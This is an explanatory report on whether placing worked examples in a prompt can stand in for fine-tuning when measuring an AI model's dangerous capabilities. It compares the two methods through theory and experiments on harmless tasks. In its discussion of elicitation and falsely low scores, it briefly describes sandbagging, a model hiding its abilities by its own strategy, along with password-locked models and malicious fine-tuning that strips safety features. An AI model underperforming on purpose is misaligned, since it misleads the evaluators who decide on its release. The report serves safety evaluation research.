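# In-context demonstrations as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning when measuring dangerous capabilities

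## Why evaluators compare demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers run these evaluations on large language models, whose output depends on the prompt (the text the model receives) and the weights (the billions of numbers set by training). Both can change after the evaluation, because users write prompts that the evaluator never tried, and anyone with the right access can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training.

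An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become after fine-tuning can fine-tune it and test the result. It is cheaper to leave the weights unchanged, put worked examples of the task in the prompt, and measure how far the score rises. Experiments are needed to determine how well this predicts the fine-tuned model's result, and the answer depends a good deal on what kind of prediction the evaluator needs.

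### The decision behind the test

Evaluators need a prediction when a developer is about to let other people train its model. The developer may offer fine-tuning as a service, training a copy on customers' examples and keeping it on its own servers, or it may publish the weights so that anyone can download the model and train it privately. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that people who modify someone else's model can create risks by improving its capabilities or compromising its safety features. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that a closed model comes much closer to an open one in risk once customers can fine-tune it.

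Since that brief, OpenAI has begun closing its fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, organisations new to fine-tuning lost the ability to start training jobs on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will lose it on January 6, 2027. A developer cannot withdraw published weights in this way, and users can train them without much infrastructure of their own. In *Together Post-Training*, Together AI advertises a commercial service for training open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

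A test of the unmodified model does not show what such people could do with it. The model may refuse a question that a retrained copy would answer, or fail at a task it could do after a little training. OpenAI faced this problem before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then testing the trained versions. This procedure, which they call malicious fine-tuning, imitates a fine-tuning attack, in which someone fine-tunes a model to perform a harmful task. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method to help establish whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework.

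European rules also ask developers to look beyond a model's default behaviour. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a European Union document for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, defines "model elicitation" as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to attain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that match the abilities of potential misuse actors, and the code includes fine-tuning and prompt engineering among its examples. Listing both methods does not make one a substitute for the other, though a developer short of time may be tempted to treat them that way.

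The in-context test is attractive because it needs no training run or access to the weights. An outside evaluator who can only send text to a model can still run it, although long prompts use many tokens.

### The same ten examples, used twice

A harmless task shows how the two methods work. A gardening magazine wants a model to read letters about sick plants and name the likely cause from five options: too much water, too little light, pests, fungus or poor soil. An evaluator has ten letters, each with an expert's answer, and another 100 with answers for the test. Each of the ten letters, together with its answer, is a demonstration, meaning a question with a good answer that the evaluator can use in a prompt or a training run.

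To use them in the prompt, the evaluator pastes in the ten demonstrations one after another, adds a test letter without its answer, and lets the model continue the text. The model computes how probable each answer is, given everything that comes before it. With x for a letter, y for a cause and θ for the weights, that probability is

p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₀, y₁₀, x).

The demonstrations don't change the model's weights θ, so the evaluator has to supply all ten again with each test letter. If the model gets more of the 100 letters right with the demonstrations than without them, the improvement is in-context learning. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, call each demonstration a "shot". Few-shot learning uses a handful of shots, and many-shot learning uses dozens to thousands. Agarwal and colleagues used up to 8,192 shots, which became practical only when the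 maximum prompt length grew from a few thousand tokens in GPT-3 to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A shot curve plots a model's score against the number of demonstrations in the prompt. The score does not always rise with more demonstrations. When Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro competition mathematics problems with human-written solutions, its score on new problems peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then declined. An evaluator who tries only one number of demonstrations may therefore miss the best score the method can give.

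For fine-tuning, the evaluator puts the same ten demonstrations in a training file. In the simplest version, the training program feeds the model the first letter on its own and reads off the probability of the expert's answer. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would make that answer more probable, and shifts each weight slightly in the helpful direction. The program repeats this with the other nine letters and usually goes through the file several times. The procedure is gradient descent, and the quantity it reduces is the loss

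L(θ) = −[log p_θ(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p_θ(y₁₀ | x₁₀)].

After fine-tuning, the model has new weights, θ′. The evaluator now tests it with each letter alone, leaving the demonstrations out of the prompt because any effect they had is already in the weights. The relevant probability is p_θ′(y | x).

This is called supervised fine-tuning because someone supplies the right answers. Ten is the smallest number of examples that OpenAI accepts. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements from 50 to 100. It also warns of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and learns little that it can apply to new ones. The 100 test letters must therefore stay out of the training file.

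Reinforcement learning doesn't need the written answers, only a way of scoring attempts. In the cycle that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the model produces several candidate answers to each question, a grader scores them, and a weight update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In the gardening case, the model could write out its reasoning before naming a cause, and the grader would award a point if the cause was right. Over many rounds, the model can learn a way of working that nobody demonstrated. Prompting has a partial equivalent, which Agarwal and colleagues call Reinforced ICL. They sampled the model's own solutions to a set of problems, kept those that reached the correct final answer, and used them as demonstrations. The prompt then contains the results of one round of trial and error, but the weights have not changed and the cycle does not continue.

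LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes both kinds of fine-tuning cheaper. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix W, whereas LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4 per cent as many. This saving can make fine-tuning affordable for a small research team or a small group of attackers. But LoRA can make only a restricted set of changes to the model, so a score from a LoRA run is not always a good guide to what full fine-tuning would achieve.

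### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

When demonstrations raise a score, they may have elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The model may have been able to diagnose plants all along, and the ten letters only made clear that it should choose from five causes. Or it may have known little about fungus and learned the symptoms from the letters. The European code's definition of elicitation includes enhancing capabilities, so it is broad enough to cover both cases.

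Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give more exact definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, though they call them informal because they knew of no rigorous account. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, since the model could then look up every answer. If a suitable prompt exists but the developer does not know it, the capability is hidden from the developer. It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because someone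 may yet find a prompt that brings it out.

Demonstrations fit this rule imperfectly, because a long enough prompt can also supply knowledge. With ten letters about plants in the prompt, the model still has to do the diagnosing, but several thousand would cover most of what goes wrong in a garden, and the model could often look up the answer. Agarwal and colleagues improved Gemini's translations from English into Bemba, a language on which language models did poorly at the time, by putting 997 translated sentences in the prompt. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from vocabulary that the model had lacked. Their mathematics results look more like elicitation. Long lists of unsolved problems, followed by only four worked ones, did about as well as prompts full of solutions, or better. Since the unsolved problems contained no methods to copy, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the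 model already had the relevant knowledge and that the prompt helped to "locate" it.

An attacker does not care whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing a capability excludes some that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that people with the weights could then exploit. They also set aside very large fine-tuning runs that teach a model new capabilities, which a small elicitation test cannot anticipate. A developer about to publish weights would want an estimate that includes both kinds of capability. Demonstrations in a prompt seem most likely to give a good estimate where fine-tuning would mainly elicit existing abilities, and to fall short where it would teach a great deal.

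### Three standards for a stand-in

An in-context test can stand in for fine-tuning in a strong sense or in a weaker one:

- On the level standard, the in-context score equals the fine-tuned score, apart from measurement error.
- On the ranking standard, in-context scores put models (or tasks) in the same order as fine-tuned scores do.
- On the lower-bound standard, the in-context score never exceeds the fine-tuned score.

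In a hypothetical case, three models take a test scored out of 100, and a developer has decided not to publish the weights of any model that could reach 60 after fine-tuning.

| Model | Score with demonstrations in the prompt | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 |
| B | 42 | 63 |
| C | 56 | 84 |

The ranking and the lower bound both hold, and both columns put C first and A last. But the scores with demonstrations badly understate the level, because no model reaches 60 with demonstrations in the prompt, while B and C both exceed it after fine-tuning. The middle column is good enough for a developer who only wants to know which model to examine first, but a developer who read its scores as levels would publish B and C, which its own rule forbids.

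In this example, fine-tuning always multiplies the in-context score by 1.5, so a developer who knew the factor could correct for it. But finding the factor requires fine-tuning at least some of the models, and the factor may not hold for the next model or a different task. A lower bound is useful without this correction, but only when it is high enough. An in-context score of 70 would settle the question for this developer, because fine-tuning could only raise the score, but a score of 42 would leave the question open.

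A prompted score can fail even as a lower bound on the fine-tuned score, because a fine-tuning run with poor data or badly chosen settings may leave a model worse than a good prompt would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a more speculative possibility, that models with a different architecture might learn abilities in context that gradient descent cannot effectively train into them. The fine-tuned score is therefore also an estimate. It reflects what one team achieved with one set of examples, and a better-equipped attacker might do better. Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model does not reveal what it could gain from tools or from software that lets it act as an agent. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation in general "a messy empirical question", and this applies to both prompted and fine-tuned scores.

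### The cost of a falsely low score

The in-context test can score a model too high or too low. For safety, the worse error is a low score for a model that fine-tuning would make dangerous, as with models B and C. A falsely high score may cause a delay or some unnecessary safeguards, but developers tend to discover the error because an alarming result gives them a strong reason to fine-tune the model and check. A reassuring result gives them no such reason, so if they use the in-context test to decide which models to fine-tune, they will not check the models with falsely low scores.

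The resulting harm depends on the kind of access. A company that trains customers' models on its own servers can still intervene later. For example, OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model against 13 categories of harmful content and blocks those that fail too often. But a company can't recall weights it has published. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that failure to elicit a model's capabilities "could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions".

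A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of ability. It may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability because of an instruction, its training or a strategy of its own. *The Elicitation Game* studied models with deliberately hidden abilities and found a coding task on which only fine-tuning brought the ability out. Or the model may decline to answer. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score mixes the refusal rate (the share of questions the model declines) with competence (the share it would get right if it tried them all). One of METR's most urgent requests in its review of gpt-oss was that OpenAI report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and specify which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of capability.

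## Theory: what a prompt and a weight update can each carry

If a prompt full of demonstrations changed a model's behaviour in the same way as a training run on those demonstrations, an evaluator could use the prompt in place of the training run without further evidence. One well-known account of in-context learning likens it to gradient descent, and another likens it to recognising a task from the model's original training. Researchers established both accounts for systems far simpler than the models that evaluators test. In a preprint from October 2026, two researchers derived a limit on how far fine-tuning can outperform a prompt that holds however the model learns from the prompt.

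### In-context learning as gradient descent

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that rely on attention layers. An attention layer revises its representation of one piece of text by adding up information from other pieces, with more weight on those that match it closely. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that the output of a simplified attention layer can equal the result of one step of gradient descent.

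Suppose the model must learn a rule y = Wx from N pairs of numbers, starting from W = 0. One gradient step of size η on the squared error gives

W = (η/N)(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N),

so the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N)[y₁(x₁x) + … + y_N(x_N x)].

The simplified attention layer also computes the second line. Each demonstration contributes its answer yᵢ, weighted by the product of its input and the new input, which measures how well the two match. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new input of 3, the gradient step sets W to 2, which gives a prediction of 6. The attention sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

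This shows that a layer could work this way. To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on randomly generated regression tasks with ten demonstrations each. Its predictions closely matched those of the gradient step, and so did its weights once corrected for scale. Stacks of several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and behaved like an improved version of gradient descent. The match was worse with the standard attention used in language models, and von Oswald and colleagues describe their findings as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems.

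Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which studied models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. The correspondence with gradient descent held in linear settings. With nonlinear layers and real data, it stayed close for bicycle rentals when the inputs were suitably scaled, but weakened for Californian house prices, where the inputs are skewed and include extreme values. The researchers treat the theory as a guide to designing better systems and do not claim that language models literally run gradient descent when they read a prompt.

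Even an exact match would not make a shot curve equal a fine-tuning curve, because the step in this theory changes W, a small set of numbers that exists only while the model processes the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights θ. The model's fixed number of layers also limits how many in-context steps it can take, while a training run can take as many as the budget allows.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

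On the other account, demonstrations help the model work out which familiar task it is facing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast collection of documents. Each document has some underlying pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that can infer the concept will predict the next word better, and it can use the same skill on a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then names Marie Curie. Its prediction averages over the possible concepts:

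p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

As demonstrations accumulate, the last factor concentrates on the concept they share. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes as accurate as possible as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. They assume that the pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators of word sequences, and that the language model reproduces that mixture exactly. They also assume that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the mixture and is distinct enough from the others.

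In tests on small models trained on artificial text with five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, though in some settings a few demonstrations did worse than none. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining.

That failure suggests that when pretraining hardly covered a task, demonstrations might leave the score low even though fine-tuning would teach the task. But Xie and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning their models on the missing concepts would have worked. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later versions of the theory with weaker assumptions, including a bound on the in-context error that shrinks in proportion to the length of the prompt. Researchers have also fitted a Bayesian scaling law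 to models with safety training. These results cover only the shot curve, and for a real model both that curve and the fine-tuning curve have to be measured.

### A law for both methods

The October preprint compares the two methods by their results. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) measures what a model gains from a set of data in bits. Each doubling of the probability the model gives the right answer counts as one bit. If demonstrations raise that probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the model has gained two bits.

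They treat each method as a way of building a memory. From a prompt, the model computes a cache, a store of intermediate results that it consults when it reaches the test question. A training run writes the data into the weights. For either memory, averaged over test questions, their law is

expected gain = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

The information stored about the query is how many bits a perfect reader of the memory could gain over a prediction made without the data. Prior repair is how much the model could improve by correcting its starting expectations about what answers look like and how often each occurs. The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory could support.

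The proof is short. Write p₀ for the probability the model gave the right answer at the start, p for the probability it gives with the memory Z, and P* for the true probabilities. Then

log₂(p/p₀) = log₂[P*(Q | Z)/P*(Q)] + log₂[P*(Q)/p₀] − log₂[P*(Q | Z)/p],

because everything on the right cancels except p and p₀. The averages of the three logarithms on the right are the three terms of the law. Since this is an identity, it needs no assumption about the model's architecture or how it learns, and it applies to a commercial language model as much as to a toy one. The hard part is finding the values of the terms.

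Prior repair explains why demonstrations help even when their labels are random, as Min and colleagues reported in 2022. In the gardening example, random labels would mean keeping the ten letters but shuffling the experts' answers among them. The prompt would no longer show which symptoms go with which cause, but it would still show that the task is about sick plants and that the answer must be one of five short phrases. Chlon and Huang prove that a context with no information about the query can gain at most the prior repair. They explain that randomly labeled demonstrations provide this repair by establishing the format, the set of labels and the subject.

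An evaluator therefore can't assume that scores rise with more demonstrations because of the knowledge those demonstrations contain. Chlon and Huang address this with a control that has the same form but no relevant content, which a prompt with shuffled answers would approximate. If the control raises the score as much as the real demonstrations do, the model has mostly learned what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Fine-tuning could teach the same thing, so this part of the gain doesn't by itself favour either method.

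### The most that fine-tuning can add

The law sets a ceiling on both methods. Let G* be the most that a given set of data can provide, which is all the information it contains about the query plus the prior repair. If all the data fit in the prompt, a transformer's cache retains everything in them, and the only loss is in decoding:

in-context gain = G* − in-context decoding loss.

A fine-tuned model can't hold more information about the test answers than the data it learned from, and its own decoding loss can't be negative, so

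fine-tuned gain ≤ G*.

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that fine-tuning on the same data can beat the in-context result by at most the in-context decoding loss.

Suppose the gardening magazine expands its list to 16 causes, and the model initially gives each a probability of 1/16. The letters are so vague that even the best possible predictor, given the ten demonstrations, could only narrow a new case to two equally likely causes. It would give the right one a probability of 1/2, a gain of 3 bits, so G* is 3. With the demonstrations in the prompt, the evaluator measures a gain of 2.2 bits. The decoding loss is therefore 0.8 bits, which is the most that fine-tuning on the same ten letters can add. A gain of the full 0.8 bits would raise the typical probability of the right cause from about 0.29 to 0.5.

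The evaluator, however, doesn't know the figure of 3. A perfect prediction would have gained 4 bits, so the measurement leaves 1.8 bits unexplained, and the evaluator can't tell how much of that comes from vague letters and how much from the model making poor use of its prompt. The evaluator can say only that fine-tuning will add no more than 1.8 bits, the gap to a perfect prediction. Many test questions have one fixed answer that a perfect predictor would know without any demonstrations. For those, the ceiling is a perfect score, so the bound rules out nothing. The problem is worse when a model refuses or sandbags, because its answers may be poor even though its cache holds everything it needs. The whole shortfall then counts as decoding loss, which fine-tuning may be able to remove.

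Chlon and Huang could estimate the decoding loss directly only on data they had designed. They trained a small transformer of about 104,000 weights on artificial regression tasks whose true probabilities they could calculate. When all the examples fitted in the context window, the prompt gained 2.7 to 7.0 bits on a block of 16 test items, with an estimated decoding loss of only 0.27 to 0.43 bits. Fine-tuning could therefore have added very little, and every training schedule they tried on their tuning tasks made the model worse. The in-context result was close to the ceiling, but it exceeded what fine-tuning achieved and so failed the lower-bound standard.

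Chlon and Huang had no such calculation for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so they had to run the fine-tune. They gave it four 64-token passages of Shakespeare, either in the prompt or as training data with one update per passage, and tested it on other passages. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, or 22 to 35 bits over a passage. By the bound, the in-context decoding loss must be at least that large. They attribute this loss to prior repair that the prompt did not do, since the four passages held no information about the test passages beyond what Shakespeare's text is like in general.

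An evaluator hoping to avoid fine-tuning needs an upper limit on the decoding loss, but the GPT-2 experiment gives only a lower limit, because a better fine-tune might reveal a larger loss. The experiment also requires the training run that the in-context test was supposed to replace. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to continue extracts from a 512-token passage. It needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token with the passage in the prompt, compared with 2.91 to 6.64 after one or four rounds of training on the passage. After sixteen rounds it had memorised the text and needed only 0.23 to 0.36. An evaluator who had stopped at four rounds would have concluded that the prompt was the stronger method.

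### Cases outside the bound

The bound compares a prompt and a fine-tune that use the same data, but an attacker may have more data than any prompt can hold. In Chlon and Huang's small transformer, which had a window of 16 examples, the in-context gain levelled off at about 7 bits however many examples were available. Fine-tuning gained only 0.9 bits from 32 examples but 10.7 bits from 1,024, close to the 11.5-bit ceiling for any method. Current models have far larger windows, but an attacker's library of technical documents could still exceed them.

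The bound can fail to hold for reinforcement learning, even when the initial demonstrations fit easily in the prompt. Its derivation assumes that each memory comes from its own data plus randomness unrelated to the test answers. When a grader scores a model's attempts, every score adds information about right answers that the demonstrations did not contain. Chlon and Huang do not discuss reinforcement learning, but their assumption implies that the graded attempts would also have to count as data and go into the prompt. Reinforced ICL does this for a single round of attempts, but a long training run can generate many more than would fit.

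Bits also measure something different from accuracy, which most capability tests report. In one of Chlon and Huang's comparisons, on a dataset of speech sounds, a model that learned from examples in its context needed 0.61 bits per label, while a conventional model trained on the same examples needed 0.81. Yet the trained model was slightly more accurate. It was overconfident about some of the labels it got wrong, which a measure in bits penalises heavily. When two options are nearly tied, a small gain in bits can also produce a large gain in accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 on every two-option question, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.55. The gain is only 0.29 bits per question, but if the model always picks the likelier option, its accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent.

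## Experiments that give both methods the same examples

Nobody can yet calculate how much performance a commercial model loses by using its prompt poorly, so researchers measure the difference between prompting and fine-tuning on harmless tasks. They give both methods the same examples, in sets of increasing size, and plot performance against the number of examples to get a shot curve for prompting and a fine-tuning curve. Typically the shot curve starts higher but flattens, while the fine-tuning curve keeps rising. The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting is called the crossover point. It varies with the task and the model, and the shot curve alone gives little indication of where it is or how much fine-tuning will improve performance beyond it.

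### The early evidence for many-shot prompting

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues argued that many-shot prompting could make fine-tuning less necessary. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 11 tasks, including translation, summarisation, planning and competition mathematics, and found that long prompts beat short ones on all of them. The best number of demonstrations ranged from 50 on a set of reasoning puzzles to 8,192 on a task about strings of digits. They concluded that many-shot learning "performs comparably to fine-tuning".

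That conclusion rests on translation from English into two languages, Bemba and Kurdish. Agarwal and colleagues used either 250 or 997 sentence pairs, once in the prompt and once as training data, and scored each translation by how far its characters and words overlapped with a reference version. On Bemba the two methods were almost level. Gemini scored 28.3 with one demonstration, 47.2 with 997 in the prompt and 47.7 after fine-tuning on 997. On Kurdish the corresponding scores were 39.5, 44.0 and 46.5, so the long prompt gave less than two-thirds of the improvement that fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning's lead on Kurdish grew from 1.1 points with 250 examples to 2.5 with 997.

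Their other comparisons with trained models were less closely matched. On news summaries, Gemini's best prompts came close to PEGASUS and mT5, but those are different models that other teams had specialised for summarisation. On the digit task, the comparison was with a small transformer trained from random weights. Other studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite have mixed results. Mosbach and colleagues found full fine-tuning generally ahead with 16 examples, while Bertsch and colleagues found many-shot prompting generally ahead of LoRA on classification tasks.

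The translation tests also showed that an evaluator's ranking of models can depend on the number of demonstrations in the prompt, even before any fine-tuning. With few demonstrations, Claude 3 Opus was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at translating into Bemba, but with 997 it was much worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model that began well behind Claude, caught up with it.

### Gemma-2 on 23 reasoning tasks

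At the end of 2025, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues published a broader comparison in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They tested Google's open-weight Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for the best language models of 2022. In one task, the model reads a series of steps and turns and must say whether the walker ends up back at the start. Most tasks have 250 questions. Bornschein and colleagues kept 100 of these for testing, which left about 150 to use as demonstrations or training data.

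Before fine-tuning a model, researchers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, mainly how far to move the weights at each step and how many times to go through the examples. These choices can change the result a good deal. Researchers often make them by trying several combinations on a separate set of labelled examples, but a team with only 30 examples can't set many aside. Bornschein and colleagues had the model predict the answer to each example before training on it, so every example served first as a test question and then as training data. They tried 15 combinations for each task and kept the one with the best running score. They repeated each experiment five times, which left a margin of error of about two points on the averages.

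For prompting, they report the best result among prompts with 1 to 100 demonstrations. The table below shows the averages over the 23 tasks, in per cent. The last column is for a combined method, in which they fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained demonstrations.

| Gemma-2 model | Examples available | Demonstrations in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
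| 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 2B | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9B | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27B | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

Prompting does well by the ranking standard here, since the 27B model is first and the 2B model last in every column. But this is an easy test, because almost any sensible measure would rank three sizes of one model family in that order. The gaps between the models are less stable. The 27B model led the 9B model by 7.5 points when both were prompted with up to 30 demonstrations, but by only 2.9 points when both were fine-tuned on 150 examples. Shifts like that could easily reverse the ranking of two similarly sized models from different developers.

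The prompted scores clearly fail the level standard. An evaluator who had only 30 examples and relied on those scores would have underestimated the scores after fine-tuning on 150 examples by 13.5 points for the 2B model, 12.6 for the 9B and 8.0 for the 27B. Suppose a developer had decided not to publish any model that could reach 65 per cent. None of the three models reaches that score with demonstrations in the prompt, but the 9B and 27B models exceed it after fine-tuning on 150 examples, and all three exceed it with the combined method.

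No constant factor would correct the prompted scores either. The later fine-tuned score is 1.36 times the 30-example prompted score for the 2B model, 1.22 times for the 9B and 1.12 times for the 27B. A developer who fine-tuned only the 2B model and applied its factor to the 27B would predict 88 per cent, but the actual score was 72.6. Adding the 2B model's 13.5-point difference instead would predict 78.1, which is closer but still more than five points too high, even within a single model family.

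The slope of the shot curve is no more informative. As the number of available examples rose from 30 to 150, the best prompted scores changed by less than a point, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning gained 23.4 points on the 2B model, 16.9 on the 9B and 10.0 on the 27B. All three models could still get more from the examples after the shot curve went flat, though an evaluator who saw only that curve might reasonably conclude otherwise.

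With 30 examples, the lower-bound standard fails as well, since prompting beat fine-tuning by 9.9, 4.3 and 2.0 points in order of model size. The 2.0-point difference is too small to be strong evidence. The 4.3-point difference depends on the training method, because LoRA raised the 9B model's fine-tuned score from 52.8 to 59.1 per cent, above the 57.1 per cent for prompting. The LoRA runs also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that computes each weight update, so the improvement may not be due to LoRA alone. A failure in this direction matters less for safety than an underestimate does, because if a prompt can raise a model to a dangerous score, its users can reach that score without training it.

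### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations

The combined method needs no additional data. In the gardening example, the training program would put a few of the other letters and their answers before each letter, as in a few-shot prompt, and train the model on the whole sequence instead of one letter at a time. The evaluator would also supply demonstrations with each new letter when testing the model. Bornschein and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from including one demonstration. Using up to about five helped a little more, and beyond that the scores levelled off or fell.

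With 150 examples, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 16.8 points on the 2B model, 9.0 on the 9B and 9.2 on the 27B. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. A developer who fine-tuned the 9B model in the usual way would have measured 69.7 per cent and missed nine points that the same examples could provide. The method also beat prompting by 7.7 to 18.1 points with only 30 examples. If "the fine-tuned score" means the best result anyone can get by changing the weights, the prompted score was still a lower bound in this experiment, though a very loose one.

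Small trained models also outscored larger prompted ones. After combined training on 150 examples, the 2B model scored 67.5 per cent, higher than the 27B model scored with any prompt. In a smaller check, Qwen-3 models judged whether sports sentences were plausible. A 1.7B model reached 58 per cent with 100 examples, while a 30B model stayed at about 47 per cent with prompting, however many demonstrations it was given. If a large model passes a prompted test, a developer therefore cannot safely assume that its smaller models need no further testing.

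### Tasks that depart from the average

On some tasks, the gap is much larger than the average. In one, which Agarwal and colleagues had also used, the model reads 20 binary digits and must state, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. With up to 300 demonstrations in the prompt, the 27B Gemma model got fewer than 2 per cent of the sequences completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right, and the combined method needed only about 30. A prompted test would therefore have put the model's ability near zero, even though it could learn the rule through training. If a dangerous task depended on a mechanical procedure like this one, the in-context test could miss almost all of the risk.

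On a set of 11 language tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, the two methods scored about the same. Fine-tuning scored 77.7, 81.2 and 82.6 per cent in order of model size, and prompting scored 74.9, 82.1 and 82.5. An evaluator who accepted errors of about three points could have used either method. On translation from Bemba and Kurdish into English, both forms of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that Gemma's translation skills came mostly from pretraining, that the examples were too few to add much, and that the weight updates may have made its English somewhat less fluent.

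Their BIG-Bench Hard results also apply only to short, direct answers, because the demonstrations gave each question and its answer with no reasoning in between. On the multi-step arithmetic task, neither form of fine-tuning averaged more than about 5 per cent over the course of training, even with the largest model. When Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro demonstrations with the working written out, it solved more than 80 per cent of the same kind of problem. Gemini is a stronger model, so the demonstrations can't account for the whole difference. But current capability evaluations usually let a model reason before it answers, and the curves for both methods might look quite different under those conditions.

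### Simple word tasks, from 4 examples to 32

A comparison from November 2026 follows both curves through very small numbers of examples. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, were mainly interested in whether one AI model can edit another's weights directly, but they needed prompting and fine-tuning as reference points. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, on six simple tasks. It had to give a word's opposite, a country's capital, a verb's past tense or the French for an English word, and to double a number or add seven to it. Without demonstrations it scored almost nothing, usually because it copied the input. The average scores, in per cent, were:

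| Examples | Demonstrations in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 68.1 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 86.3 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

Prompting is well ahead with four examples, but it levels off near 89 per cent, and both kinds of fine-tuning catch up between 16 and 32 examples. Full fine-tuning is still improving at 32 examples, though the average is already 90 per cent, which leaves little room to improve. On tasks this simple, a prompted score comes close to meeting the level standard once there are 16 demonstrations.

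These results probably overstate how well fine-tuning works with very few examples. Skianis and Likas chose the fine-tuning settings using 30 more labelled examples, which the prompts did not contain. Someone with only four examples would have had to guess the settings and would probably have done worse.

Prompted scores also fail the ranking standard across tasks, which the averages don't show. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, doubling a number was the model's weakest task, at 80.6 per cent. After LoRA training on the same 16 examples, it was the strongest, at 99.1 per cent. Naming capitals fell from first, at 97.0 per cent, to fourth, at 88.0 per cent. An evaluator who used prompted scores to prioritise abilities for fine-tuning tests would have put doubling last.

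The two methods gave the same output on 81 to 83 per cent of test questions. This is weak evidence that they bring out the same ability, because two methods that are both right nearly nine times in ten will agree on most questions anyway. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its wrong answer only 13 to 18 per cent of the time. The two methods can therefore get similar scores while solving somewhat different sets of questions, which matters if a few particular questions represent the most dangerous steps in a task.

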